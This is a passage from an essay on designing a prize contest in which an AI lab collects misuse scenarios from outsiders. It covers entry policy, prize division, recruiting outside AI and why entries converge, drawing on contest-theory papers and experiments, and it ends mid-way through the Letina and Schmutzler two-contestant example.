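*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) combines the two effects in one model. The model's version for ideation contests fits a misuse-scenario contest fairly well, but it assumes that all entrants are equally capable, which a pharmacist and a student writing about drug doses are not.

In the model, the quality of an entry has three parts:

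quality = b + r(e) + noise

Here b is a base that every entrant starts from, and r(e) is what e hours of work add. The noise represents the organiser's taste, which entrants discover only when the judges score. Extra hours help less and less, so Terwiesch and Xu use r(e) = t ln e, where t measures how much work matters. Every doubling of an entrant's hours then adds the same amount, about 0.69t. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. It has an average of zero, a scale of m and a standard deviation of about 1.28m. The Gumbel distribution is convenient because the highest of n independent draws has an expected value of exactly m ln n. This term is the parallel path effect, and it equals 5.0m for 150 entrants and 5.7m for 300.

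The effort effect takes a little more work. Suppose the best entry wins the whole prize A, an hour of work costs an entrant c, and all the other entrants work e hours. With Gumbel noise, an entrant who works x hours wins with probability

x^(t/m) / (x^(t/m) + (n − 1) e^(t/m))

If x equals e, this is 1/n, as it should be. At that point, one more hour raises the chance of winning by about t(n − 1)/(m n² e). The hour is therefore worth A times that amount, and entrants stop working when its value has fallen to its cost, c. Solving for e gives the hours that everyone works in equilibrium:

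e = A t (n − 1) / (m c n²)

When there are many entrants, (n − 1)/n² is close to 1/n, so doubling their number roughly halves the hours each one works. Entrants also work less when m is large, because the result then depends more on luck.

The expected quality of the best entry is b + t ln e + m ln n, where b is baseline quality, e is the effort each entrant puts in, n is the number of entrants, and t and m set how much work and luck matter. Doubling a large field roughly halves each entrant's effort, which lowers the expected quality of the best entry by about 0.69t, but having twice as many entries raises it by 0.69m. More entrants therefore help if luck matters more than work (m > t).

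People will enter only if their expected winnings, A/n, cover the cost of their work, ce. Substituting the formula for e, this requires t(n − 1)/n to be at most m. In a large field, this is almost the same as requiring t to be at most m, which is also the condition for a larger field to help. So in any contest of this kind worth entering, one more entrant raises the expected quality of the best entry. Terwiesch and Xu conclude that an organiser who cares only about the best entry should let everybody in. An organiser who cares about the average entry should not, because extra entrants reduce everyone's effort and extra draws don't raise the average.

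### From 150 entrants to 300

To apply these formulas to the invented lab, suppose it offers its $250,000 as a single prize, entrants value an hour at $50, and judges score out of ten. Let m be 1 point and t be 0.5, though both values are guesses.

| Entrants | Hours each | Hours in total | Best entry, compared with 300 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 1,250 | 2.85 points lower |
| 30 | 81 | 2,417 | 1.17 points lower |
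| 150 | 16.6 | 2,483 | 0.35 points lower |
| 300 | 8.3 | 2,492 | – |
| 600 | 4.2 | 2,496 | 0.35 points higher |

Going from 150 entrants to 300 cuts each person's work from 16.6 hours to 8.3, which lowers the average entry by 0.34 points. The extra entries add 0.69 points to the best entry, for a net gain of 0.35. The lab gets about the same total hours of work either way, but with 300 entrants those hours are spread over twice as many ideas.

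The lab wants several good entries, not one, so the gain of a third of a point understates the value of 150 more entries. In the same model, doubling the field raises the number of entries above any high bar by about 42%. If 150 entrants would produce seven scenarios worth testing, 300 would produce about ten. With the 300-word first stage described earlier, the additional reading takes only about ten hours.

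The gain depends heavily on t. The best entry improves by 0.55 points if t is 0.2, but by only 0.07 if t is 0.9. If t is 1.2, no more than six people can enter without expecting to lose money. A lab can roughly estimate m from the spread of its judges' scores, though differences in skill and judging errors also widen that spread. It can't estimate t from a single contest, because it would need to see how the same kind of people behave in fields of different sizes.

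The gain also depends on how independent the entries are. If 210 of the 300 entrants write about persuasion, the lab has far fewer than 300 independent draws, and m ln n overstates the gain.

Every entrant also has to read the rules and fill in the form before improving their entry. If this takes eight hours, worth $400, the example contest can support only about 313 entrants before the next one expects to lose money. If it takes two hours, the limit is about 1,250. Terwiesch and Xu point out that an organiser may gain by paying part of this cost, and show that the best entry fee in an ideation contest is zero. A fee would keep out some frivolous entries, but the organiser would lose more from the entrants it deters than from reading the extra short forms.

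### The older advice and a correction

Terwiesch and Xu argued against earlier models by Taylor, Fullerton and McAfee, and Che and Gale, all of which favoured restricting entry. In the Fullerton and McAfee and the Che and Gale models, the ideal number of entrants could be as low as two. Two rivals are enough to give each other competition, and each still has an even chance of winning. The example above shows why this is attractive, since two entrants would work 625 hours each. But with only two ideas to choose from, the best entry is almost three points worse than with 300.

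The older advice suits jobs in which work matters much more than luck. If t is twice m, the entry condition allows exactly two entrants. A lab that knows which danger it wants to measure and needs someone to build a careful test is closer to this case, so it should approach a few strong teams.

Terwiesch and Xu's 2008 paper contains an error, though not in the part used here. They also modelled contests in which entrants differ in expertise, and wrongly concluded that every entrant works less as the field grows. In his doctoral thesis, *Innovation and Crowdsourcing Contests* (2015), Körpeoğlu showed that they had solved an equation by a method that doesn't apply to it. He and his adviser, Soo-Haeng Cho, later published the correction as *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*. More rivals reduce an expert's chance of winning, but they also raise the standard of the best rival,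 whom the expert has to beat. For the strongest entrants, the second effect can outweigh the first, so they work harder. Open entry is therefore the best choice more often than Terwiesch and Xu thought.

Körpeoğlu obtained the same effort formula for ideation contests with Gumbel noise, but found that other kinds of noise can reverse the effect of more entrants on effort. In one of his examples, the noise has a ceiling and most entries fall fairly close to it, so effort varies with (n − 1)/n, which rises slightly as the field grows. Even then, another 150 entrants can add almost nothing to a field of 150, because the expected best draw is already within m/150 of the ceiling.

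The case for a large field therefore depends on a few scenarios being far better than the rest. That seems likely for misuse scenarios, since a lab gains little from familiar ones, but OpenAI published no scores that could confirm it. Körpeoğlu proved that open entry is best once the noise is large enough, whatever its distribution. He also found that open entry is more likely to be best when the organiser wants several good entries, as a lab does.

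### Tests on programmers

TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, happened to create good conditions for testing these ideas. It split several hundred programmers into virtual rooms of at most 20, whose members competed mainly with one another, and gave everyone the same three problems at the same time. Some people who registered didn't turn up, and the number who did was rarely a multiple of 20, so the number of rivals each person faced varied for reasons unrelated to the problems.

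*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) used this variation to compare 9,661 contests on 645 problems, counting each room's attempt at a problem as one contest. In 99% of the contests, there were between 15 and 20 competitors. Each additional competitor lowered the average score by 4.63 points, from a mean of about 283. The top score fell by only 0.88 points, which was not statistically different from zero. Both effects were therefore present, and they roughly cancelled out for the top score.

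The effect of extra rivals depended on the problem. About half the problems belonged to a single category, such as geometry or simple maths, and usually had a standard solution method. In one, programmers had to work out how many playing cards could form a bridge over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. On single-category problems, each additional rival lowered the top score by 5.46 points. Other problems combined categories. One about basketball tactics needed geometry, graph theory and other maths; 338 people opened it and 47 solved it. On these problems, the effect of each additional rival was 7.65 points more favourable, for a net gain of about 2.2 points. The difference between the two kinds of problem was statistically significant, but the net gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The safest reading is that extra rivals do harm on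 routine problems but little or none on uncertain ones.

A misuse scenario is more like the basketball problem. Its author has to combine some knowledge of what AI can do with knowledge of a hospital, a bank or an airport, and there is no standard method.

Average scores hide large differences between people. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes. When there were more rivals, the weakest programmers' performance hardly changed, presumably because they had little chance of winning. Those in the middle did worse, and only about the top 5% did better. The corrected theory predicts this pattern.

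Boudreau and his co-authors then fitted a model to these results and used it to simulate increasing the number of competitors in a room from 14 to 25. The average score fell by 41 points and the highest rose by 386. The second figure calls for caution because the simulation goes well outside the range of 15 to 20 competitors in the data, and because the top score had hardly moved in the 2011 study. The 2011 scores were for a single problem, though, while the 2015 scores combined all three. The simulated gain comes entirely from the best programmers working harder, not from lucky ideas, so it does not measure the parallel path effect.

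The numbers from these contests are a poor guide to a scenario contest for several reasons. TopCoder's contestants had 75 minutes, so "effort" meant concentration. Someone with nine weeks can spend five hours or fifty, or give up, so the effort effect could be much larger. On the other hand, the programmers could see their rivals' ratings on the screen, while scenario writers can only guess at the competition. TopCoder also fixed the maximum points for each problem in advance, so no solution could be far better than a merely correct one, which limits any benefit from extra draws. A computer also scored the solutions. The direction of the result probably does carry over: extra entrants are more useful when nobody knows which approach will work. Neither study shows how much a lab would gain by going from 150 entrants to 300.

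### Where new ideas come from

A lab can choose where to look for entrants, and people from some fields are more likely to think of something its staff have missed. The model omits these differences, so every extra entrant in it is as good as the last.

The best evidence comes from InnoCentive, a company that publishes other firms' research problems and offers rewards for solutions. Lakhani (2006) reported that outsiders solved 29.5% of 166 problems that the laboratories of 26 firms had not solved. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied who won 166 such challenges involving over 12,000 scientists. They found that technically and socially marginal people did well, and attributed this to different perspectives and ways of approaching problems. In the published version, they reported that solvers were more likely to win the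 further their own field was from the field of the problem.

The scientists chose which problems to attempt, so any botanists who attempted a chemistry problem were probably those who recognised something in it. A random botanist would not necessarily do better than a chemist. The firms had also often employed people from the obvious field already, and the remaining problems were ones those people could not solve. Both points apply to an AI lab, whose staff have already written down the scenarios that occur to people who work on AI. The lab should therefore tell many different professions about the contest and let people decide whether they have something to offer.

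Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, tested a more specific version of this idea. They compared people who knew the market for a new product with people from "analogous" markets, meaning distant markets with a similar underlying problem. Because their experiment was symmetric, they could separate the effect of distance from any difference in inventiveness between the groups. They found that solutions from the analogous markets were substantially more novel but had less potential for immediate use.

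For a lab that lacks new scenarios, that is a good trade. Immediate usability in a product contest corresponds roughly to plausibility in a scenario contest, and an outsider's scenario may be implausible for a mundane reason, such as a mistaken belief about what the AI system can do. An engineer at the lab can correct that in an hour, but can't so easily supply twenty years' experience of how a hospital pharmacy actually checks prescriptions.

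An analogous field is one in which people deal with others who try to cheat or break a system. Insurance investigators, auditors, exam invigilators and customs officers all do this, mostly without thinking about AI. People who run the systems that an attacker might target, such as nurses and air traffic controllers, have a different advantage, because they know which safeguards are not followed in practice. Several of OpenAI's winning entries had titles about medicine, finance or aviation, which suggests that this kind of knowledge is useful. But OpenAI did not publish the winners' occupations, so the winners may all have been programmers with no experience in those fields.

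### Recruiting, teams and vetting

A lab that announces its contest on its own website will mainly reach people who follow AI. If this brings in 150 entrants, another 150 from the same readership will repeat many of the same ideas. The lab would do better to recruit the second 150 through professional associations, trade magazines and unions. Fifteen entrants from each of ten occupations would make up that number. The notice should state that entrants need no technical knowledge of AI, and the brief should describe the system clearly enough for people without that knowledge to take part.

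Busy professionals give up more than students to enter at all, because their time is worth more and they have to learn what the contest is about. The lab could pay invitees from these occupations a small fee, say $100, for completing the first-stage form. A hundred such fees would cost $10,000. The lab should not offer the fee to everyone, because anyone could then use a language model to fill in many forms and collect the fee for each.

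Teams can combine knowledge that few people have alone, but they reduce the number of entries. If all 300 of the invented lab's entrants paired up and pairs did no better than individuals, the best of the 150 entries would be 0.35 points worse, by the earlier calculation. Pairing is therefore worthwhile if it improves the typical entry by more than 0.35 points. A nurse and a programmer might well manage that, since each can correct the other's mistakes, but two programmers who read the same websites probably would not. The lab should allow teams without requiring them, and it could offer a page where people looking for a partner can list their occupation but not their idea.

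Vetting entrants by their qualifications may improve the entries and leaves fewer to read. In the worked example, 30 vetted entrants would each work about 81 hours, almost ten times as long as entrants in a field of 300. They would still need a starting advantage of about 1.2 points for their best entry to match the best from the larger field. Well-chosen specialists may have that advantage. But a lab that selects on qualifications will tend to choose people who resemble its own staff, and the InnoCentive results suggest that it shouldn't rely on such people for ideas the staff have missed.

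A lab that runs an open contest can also invite 30 specialists to enter under the same rules as everyone else. If the judges don't see names or qualifications, the lab will also learn whether the specialists were worth inviting. Accepting only vetted entrants is better when the subject is too dangerous for an open call, as with the biological and chemical weapons that the brief excludes.

The lab can check entrants' identities without vetting their qualifications. It needs to know whom it is paying and to stop one person from entering under several names. A limit of two entries per person is reasonable, because someone's fifth idea is rarely independent of the previous four, and without a limit a few people using language models could fill the first stage.

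### Two stages

The two-stage form saves reading time and also lets the lab start with a large field, when ideas matter most, and narrow it when effort becomes more important. If 60 of the 300 entrants go through, a finalist's chance of the prize is one in 60 instead of one in 300, so the longer entry is worth more effort. If we treat the second stage as a new contest, the formula gives about 41 hours per finalist, compared with 8.3 in a single contest of 300. This figure is rough because the finalists were selected for their ideas and no longer start level.

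TopCoder similarly let anyone join but kept a separate upper division for programmers with good ratings, which is why Boudreau and colleagues saw little disadvantage in its open admission. Nobody has a rating for writing misuse scenarios, so the lab has to use the summary instead.

The interval between stages is also a good time to help outsiders improve their entries. The lab can tell finalists which step the readers doubted, answer questions about what the system can do, and help a finalist who knows, say, hospitals find a partner who knows AI. Staff who give this help should not judge the final entries, because they will tend to favour scenarios they have improved.

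If far more than 60 summaries pass, the lab could choose finalists by lot, as some funding bodies do with grant applications. A lottery for places in the second stage could be justified because readers cannot rank 300-word summaries reliably, but the lab would lose a good scenario whenever a good summary was not drawn. Reading 20 more three-page entries takes two people ten hours in total, which is a small burden by comparison. There is also a theoretical case for awarding prizes by lot, but it does not apply to this contest's final prizes. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) finds that an organiser who wants the greatest total effort and can measure performance accurately should set a threshold and award prizes at random above it, which attracts people who would otherwise stay out. When measurement is noisier, rewarding the best performers is better, because it is the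 only way to keep them working hard. A scenario contest has noisy scores, and the lab cares more about the best entries than about total effort.

The invented lab therefore opens its first stage to any adult, alone or in a team of up to four, with no fee and at most two entries per person. It plans for 300 entrants but sets no upper limit. If 3,000 people enter, reading the first-stage entries will take 200 hours instead of 20, and on the earlier assumptions the best entry will be about 1.15 points better. The prize money alone is unlikely to attract that many people, since each entrant could expect a profit of only about $42. The lab aims its recruiting at people outside AI and asks all entrants to give their occupation on a separate page that the judges do not see.

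## Setting the number, size and kind of prizes

The invented lab has $250,000 for prizes and must decide how many winners should share it. In 1902, Francis Galton asked how a contest should divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, call his answer somewhat arbitrary because he never stated the organiser's goal. An organiser who wants as much work as possible from everybody may need different prizes from one who wants a few startling ideas.

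### What theory says about one prize and several

In Moldovanu and Sela's model, contestants differ in ability, and the more able find the work easier. Whoever does the most work wins first prize, and losers are not paid for theirs. The organiser wants to maximise the total work done by all contestants. Moving money from the first prize to a second makes the most able contestants work less, because the gap between first and second prize is smaller. It makes contestants of middling ability work harder, because they have a better chance of coming second than first.

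If the cost of work rises in proportion to the amount done, or more slowly, the organiser should give the whole sum to one winner, because splitting it would lose more work from the ablest contestants than it would gain from the rest. If each extra hour costs more than the last (a convex cost), several prizes may be better, because the ablest are already working so hard that more money would add little to their effort.

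Moldovanu and Sela assume that contestants are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a 1% chance of $100,000 as highly as a certain $1,000. Few people who need the money for living expenses would value the two equally. *Performance-Maximizing Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2017) drops this assumption for large contests and finds that when entrants dislike risk and have convex costs, many prizes that decline gradually down the ranking produce the greatest total performance. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) similarly finds that the more entrants mind losing, the more equal the best prizes become.

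A lab doesn't want the greatest total, though, and Olszewski and Siegel warn that their method is unsuitable for finding the single best innovation. For that goal, *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) finds that winner-takes-all is best once the organiser has cut the field to a shortlist. In its model, the ideal shortlist from a very large field has only two people. Such a shortlist makes sense only if the organiser can tell beforehand which entrants are most able, which a lab can't.

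The number of prizes that maximises effort also depends on luck. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) relates this number to the hazard ratio, which is the probability density at a given amount of luck divided by the chance of being luckier still. If the ratio rises with the amount of luck, a single prize gets the most work out of entrants. If it falls, splitting the money among everyone but the last-placed entrant does.

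With the Gumbel noise of Terwiesch and Xu's model, the ratio rises but is almost flat among the luckiest entries, so the number of prizes should hardly matter. Extending their formula to k equal prizes confirms this. Each of n entrants works

e = (A t / m c) × ((n − k) / (k n)) × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

hours, with A, c, t and m as in the single-prize formula. With the earlier guesses for the invented lab, one prize gets 8.3 hours from each of 300 entrants and ten prizes get 8.2. The best entry is less than a hundredth of a point worse. Among 60 finalists, ten prizes instead of one cut the hours from 41 to 38, which costs about 0.04 points.

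If the best few scenarios are much further ahead of the rest than Gumbel noise would produce, the ratio falls at the top and several prizes draw more effort from entrants than one. The hope of a rare, brilliant entry is therefore a good reason to seek many entrants, but not to offer only one prize.

By the same formula, doubling the fund to $500,000 would double everyone's hours and improve the best entry by about 0.35 points. Doubling the number of entrants to 600 would produce the same improvement, and the recruiting would cost far less than the extra $250,000.

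### Two experiments on novelty

Entrants in these models choose only how hard to work, but real entrants also choose what to write about. Suppose an entrant has two ideas, one familiar and one strange. The familiar idea has a 5% chance of finishing in the top ten and a 0.2% chance of coming first. The strange idea has a 2% chance of finishing in the top ten, because most judges will think it silly, but a 1% chance of coming first. With ten prizes of $25,000, the familiar idea would win $1,250 on average and the strange one $500. With one prize of $250,000, the familiar idea would win $500 on average and the strange one $2,500. A single prize should therefore produce stranger entries, even if nobody works harder.

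Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested this in a weekend contest with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher, a life sciences company. Entrants had 54 hours to develop software that would help small clinics and laboratories access expensive medical equipment. The 184 people who signed up formed 132 entrants (39 teams and 93 individuals). Half the entrants, chosen at random, competed for a single prize of $15,000. The other half competed for the same sum divided among the top ten, with $6,000 for first place, $3,000 for second, $1,500 for third, $900 for fourth and $600 for each of the rest. The judges didn't know which contest an entry came from.

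The number of entries was almost the same, 22 with one prize and 20 with ten. The average novelty rank, where higher is better, was 3.21 with one prize and 2.61 with ten (p = 0.04). Overall quality was also higher with one prize, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The novelty result is imprecise too, because with only 42 entries, the published standard errors are consistent with a true gap anywhere from almost zero to about 1.2 ranks.

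The evidence is too weak to attribute the result to the teams. Teams were 23 percentage points more likely to submit something when there was one prize, while individuals were slightly less likely to. The novelty gap was 0.66 among teams and 0.39 among individuals, but these figures come from 23 team entries and 19 individual ones, and the difference between the two gaps was far from significant (p = 0.62).

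A single prize might have kept people away, but the experiment cannot show whether it would have, because entrants did not know how the money would be divided when they signed up. In the longer version of the paper, released in 2020, Graff Zivin and Lyons report that entrants in both contests said they preferred several prizes. The eventual winner of the $15,000 said the same in a survey held before the results came out.

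*Creativity Contests* (Bol, LaViers and Sandvik, 2023) reports an experiment with much smaller prizes. Online workers suggested creative ways to make surveys more engaging, competing for either one $100 prize or ten $10 prizes. The researchers told some workers in each group that fellow workers would judge their ideas, and told the others that the judges would be people who commission surveys, in effect their managers.

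Offering ten prizes did not increase overall participation, and it made the ideas less creative. *The Trouble With Your Innovation Contests*, a later article on the results in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that novelty fell even among the best ideas, and that people spent less time on their ideas and wrote less. But older people and women submitted more ideas when there were ten prizes. The article suggests they were less confident that judges would recognise their creativity. This matters to a lab trying to attract nurses and customs officers, who may also doubt that an AI company's judges will take them seriously.

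People submitted more ideas, and more creative ones, when they expected their peers to judge the ideas, although the number of participants did not change. Those who expected managers as judges submitted more useful ideas, probably because managers would have to put them into practice. *How can contests motivate creativity*, a summary of the research, reports no significant interaction between the type of judge and the number of prizes, so an organiser can decide the two separately.

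In a scenario contest, the lab's engineers correspond to the managers, since they would have to build the tests. If the lab announces a panel of only engineers, it can expect careful entries about things engineers know. The lab should say in the brief if the panel will include a nurse and an auditor, so that people in those jobs know someone like them will read their entries.

OpenAI split its prize money equally among ten winners, as did the experiment with ten $10 prizes, and more evenly than Graff Zivin and Lyons did with their graded prizes. Both experiments therefore suggest that OpenAI's entries were less novel than those one large prize would have produced. But the evidence is thin, because one experiment had 42 entries and the other paid $10 a prize. Many of OpenAI's entrants would probably have written about persuasion whatever the prizes were.

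### Wanting several scenarios

The lab wants perhaps ten different scenarios, and neither experiment measured how much the entries differed. A single large prize could lead 300 people to pursue 300 different ideas, or lead them all to pursue whatever they think will shock the judges most.

A lab that wants ten scenarios doesn't necessarily need to award ten prizes. The lab receives all 300 entries and, if the rules allow it, staff can build a test from any of them, including those that didn't win. The number of prizes matters mainly because it affects who enters and what they write.

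A lab can rely on this only to a limited extent. People who learn that the lab used their idea without paying them will complain, with some justification, and may not enter again. In an experiment with two contests in a row, winner-takes-all produced better ideas in the first contest. But only 37% of its entrants returned for the second, compared with 50% of those who had competed for 20 prizes, and the contest with several prizes did better the second time. A lab that plans to run its contest every year should take this into account.

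The best evidence for several prizes comes from advertising. In *Markets for ideas*, Kireyev (2020) fitted a model to data from a platform where big brands run contests for advertising ideas. The data covered 181 contests and 8,875 participants, according to his own account of the work, INSEAD Knowledge's *The secret to successful crowdsourcing contests*. In his simulations, sponsors would have done better to offer more prizes and limit how many one person could win. Without a limit, a few strong entrants can take several prizes, leaving everyone else less to compete for.

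Kireyev's results come from simulations, and one of the outcomes he looked at was the total quality of the ideas, which includes many adequate ideas that a lab can't use. His results are therefore weaker evidence about novelty than the two experiments. But a limit of one prize per person has no downside for the lab, so any lab that offers several prizes should adopt it.

### Three ways to divide $250,000

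The table compares ten equal prizes, a single prize, and one large prize plus six smaller ones. The smaller prizes go to the best scenario in each of six categories other than the top entry's, so a near-copy of the top entry cannot win one. The figures assume 300 equally good entrants, each of whom can win only once.

| Division | Chance of a prize | Expected payoff | Standard deviation | Value to a cautious entrant |
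|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten prizes of $25,000 | 3.3% | $833 | $4,490 | $680 |
| One prize of $250,000 | 0.3% | $833 | $14,410 | $300 |
| One of $100,000, six of $25,000 | 2.3% | $833 | $6,720 | $590 |

The expected payoff is the same in every row because the total prize money and the number of entrants don't change. The spread of payoffs is more than three times as wide with one prize as with ten. The last column shows the certain sum that a cautious entrant would accept in place of her chance of winning, assuming that she has $50,000 in savings and that each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her (logarithmic utility).

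At $50 an hour, the 8.3 hours of work in the model cost $415. A 0.3% chance of $250,000 is worth less than that to the cautious entrant, so she would stay out or submit something hasty. Either of the other divisions would make the work worthwhile for her. Someone with $500,000 in savings would value the same chance at about $680, so a single prize favours people who are already well off.

The third division is probably the best compromise, though nobody has tested this exact combination. An entrant with a strange idea can still win a prize four times as large as the others, and entrants are seven times as likely to win something as they would be with a single prize.

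Other models support parts of it. In *Performance Manipulation* (2026), people can replace creative effort with easily produced AI output, and fewer of them do so when the prizes are more unequal, which favours a large first prize. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) studies contests that take a fixed amount of effort to enter. The best design gives equal prizes to some number of top entrants. That number stays the same or falls as entry takes more effort, so a lab with a long form should offer fewer prizes than one with a short form.

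A lab may also have to compete with other contests for entrants. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work by Stouras and co-authors on organisers who compete for entrants and want the highest-quality submission. These organisers do better with several prizes if quality depends strongly on effort, and with one prize otherwise. Effort probably affects the quality of a scenario less than it affects the quality of a working attack on a model, so a lab shouldn't simply copy the prizes of a jailbreak contest.

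### Historical prizes and testable targets

People who favour large prizes often point to history. Moldovanu and Sela mention the British Longitude Act of 1714, which offered £20,000, £15,000 and £10,000 for methods of finding longitude, depending on their accuracy. They also count over 50 major aviation prizes between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1929. Graff Zivin and Lyons cite a 2012 paper by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, as evidence that money prizes can be important incentives for innovation, but add that historical contests cannot show what would have happened if the organisers had divided the money differently.

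These prizes are also a poor guide because they had objective targets. A ship's officer could check a method of finding longitude at a port whose position was known, and spectators could see whether an aeroplane had completed a flight. An inventor could therefore spend years on the problem without having to guess the judges' preferences. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) recommends prizes especially when the organiser can define a clear goal but does not know how to reach it. "A danger we have not thought of" is not such a goal, because the panel has to decide whether an entry meets it.

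A lab could partly copy the older prizes by paying a bonus if a test later shows that the danger is real. But the winner would depend on the lab to run the test, and the lab would save money by not running it. The bonus therefore makes sense only if someone outside the lab can do the testing.

### Withholding prizes and paying for failure

A scenario contest needs a rule that lets the lab make fewer awards if a category attracts only poor entries. OpenAI left itself free to do this by promising credits to "up to" ten entrants. The longitude prizes needed no such rule, because nobody could claim one without a working method.

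But entrants can't easily tell whether a lab is withholding prizes because its standards are high or because it wants to save money. If they believe there is a 30% chance that the lab will withhold any given prize, their expected payoff falls from $833 to $583, as though the lab had cut its fund by $75,000. Entrants will respond to that fear even if the lab pays every prize.

The brief should therefore say when the panel may withhold a prize. It would be reasonable to do so if every entry in a category is already on the known-scenario list, falls short of the damage threshold or misses a minimum score published in advance. An independent person should confirm the decision. The lab should also promise to divide any withheld money among the other winners, so that it saves nothing by being strict and the expected payoff stays at $833. The top prize should go to the best eligible entry even if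 the panel had hoped for something better.

A lab can encourage entrants to take risks by offering a large first prize or by reducing what entrants lose when an idea fails. Someone who spends 20 hours on a strange scenario may find that the attack would not work. In an ordinary contest, that person gets nothing for admitting it and so has a reason to hide the problem.

The invented lab could pay each of its 60 finalists $500 for a complete and honest long entry, even if it concludes that the scenario fails. This would cost $30,000, which the lab could cover by cutting each of the six smaller prizes from $25,000 to $20,000. The cautious entrant's valuation would rise only slightly, from about $590 to $620. More importantly, finalists could report a fatal flaw without losing everything, and the panel would waste less time looking for it.

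Some finalists will do the minimum and collect their $500. The lab can accept that, because its readers have already chosen these people for their ideas.

### Cash, credits, jobs and recognition

OpenAI paid its winners in API credits, which is a little odd because it rewards a good misuse plan with more use of the model. Credits are also worth more to some entrants than to others. A programmer who already pays for access to a model may value $25,000 in credits at close to $25,000, while a hospital pharmacist might value them at $1,000. With ten such awards and 300 entrants, the pharmacist's expected prize is worth $33, less than an hour's pay at the rate used above. Credits therefore attract the people whose ideas an AI lab is most likely to have had already.

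For *Cash or Non-Cash?* (2024), Riedl, Füller and colleagues ran a contest for products made from recycled materials, with prizes worth €1,000, €600 and €400. People who registered could ask for the prize in cash or in another form of the same value. Of 1,205 people, 28% chose cash, 49% chose something else, and 23% did not answer and would get cash by default.

These preferences look different once one counts who went on to submit a design:

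| Choice at registration | Share of registrants | Of these, submitted a design |
|---|---|---|
| No answer (cash by default) | 23% | 50% |
| Cash | 28% | 21% |
| Internship | 14% | 18% |
| Donation to charity | 14% | 6% |
| Workshop | 11% | 5% |
| Party with friends | 10% | 1% |

Many people liked the idea of a donation or a party as a prize, but very few of them did any work to win one. An internship did almost as well as cash.

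Letting people choose between cash and a donation may still help. In a second experiment, with 208 ideas for saving water and a prize of $50, both cash and a donation produced better ideas than no prize. Offering a choice raised quality by about 6.6%, though this was only marginally significant. When Riedl and colleagues offered the same choice to gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, none of them chose the donation, and the choice made no difference.

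The most relevant experiment for an AI company compared a commercial organiser with a non-profit one. Its 120 participants put less effort into ideas for the commercial organiser, and even less when the prize was not cash. People may be happy to work for a good cause in return for a donation, but they expect a profitable company to pay them. Riedl and colleagues recommend making cash the clearly marked default and offering alternatives to it, which a lab can easily do.

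OpenAI also used its contest to look for job candidates. The prospect of a job will attract students and young engineers, and the internship result suggests that they will do the work, but it offers little to an air traffic controller with 20 years' experience. It may also change what people write, because someone who wants an engineering job will try to show engineering skill even if the misuse they describe requires none. A lab that is hiring can say so on a separate page and let entrants tick a box to hear about vacancies, but judges should not see who ticked it.

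Recognition costs little, and Challenge Works lists non-financial incentives among the important drivers of performance in prize contests. A misuse contest can offer less recognition than most, because the lab may not be able to publish the winning entry. Publishing only the winner's name and a one-line title could help a security researcher build a reputation, but it could be awkward for a nurse whose scenario depends on a safeguard that her own hospital neglects. Winners should be able to choose public credit, a private letter to show an employer, or anonymity.

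The invented lab therefore offers one prize of $100,000, six category prizes of $20,000 each, and $500 for each of 60 finalists, for a total of $250,000. It pays in cash unless a winner asks for a donation or credits of the same value. Nobody can win more than one prize. If more than 60 summaries deserve a place in the second stage, each extra finalist will cost the lab $500.

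## Preventing entries from clustering on the same ideas

The category prizes keep near-copies of the winning entry from collecting more money, but 200 people could still write them. The lab can read those copies quickly because the first-stage form is short. The bigger problem is that the lab misses the other ideas those people might have sent.

### Why entrants converge

People who follow the same news tend to think of the same dangers, even without a prize. Published examples and shared AI tools make their ideas even more similar. If this is why entries cluster, the lab needs to recruit different entrants or write a brief that rules out the obvious ideas.

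Entries can also cluster when entrants have plenty of ideas, because each entrant has to choose which one to send. Suppose everyone believes there is a 70% chance that the panel will favour scenarios about persuasion, and that the prize will go to a random entry on the favoured subject. If 210 of 300 entrants write about persuasion, each has a 70% chance of having picked the right subject and then a 1 in 210 chance of winning, or 1 in 300 overall. The other 90 share the remaining 30%, which also gives each of them a 1 in 300 chance, so nobody gains by switching. The share of persuasion entries in OpenAI's contest could have come about this way. More entrants with the same belief would not have changed that share, but a sentence in the brief saying that persuasion could not win probably would have.

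### Two contestants on a line

*Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler, 2019) shows how a fixed prize can lead contestants to choose similar approaches even when they know of many. In its model, each approach to a problem is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and neither the contestants nor the buyer who runs the contest knows which point is best. Two contestants each pick a point, at the same cost, and the quality of their work falls in proportion to the distance between their point and the best one. The buyer gives the prize to the contestant with the better result.

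Suppose the best point is equally likely to be anywhere, Ann works at 1/4, and Ben works at 3/4. Ann wins if the best point is below 1/2, so each has an even chance. If Ann moves to 1/2, the midpoint between them shifts to 5/8, and her chance rises to 62.5%. Ben has the same reason to move inwards. They stop only when both are at 1/2, where each wins half the time. Ann would then cut her chance to 37.5% by going back to 1/4.

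Ann and Ben do equally well in the middle and at the quarter points, but the buyer does better when they are at the quarter points. With both at 1/2, the best point is anywhere from 0 to 1/2 away, so they miss it by 1/4 on average. With one at 1/4 and the other at 3/4, the nearer contestant is never more than 1/4 away, and the average miss is 1/8. If quality is 10 minus 8 times the distance, the buyer's expected score is 8 when they bunch together and 9 when they spread out.

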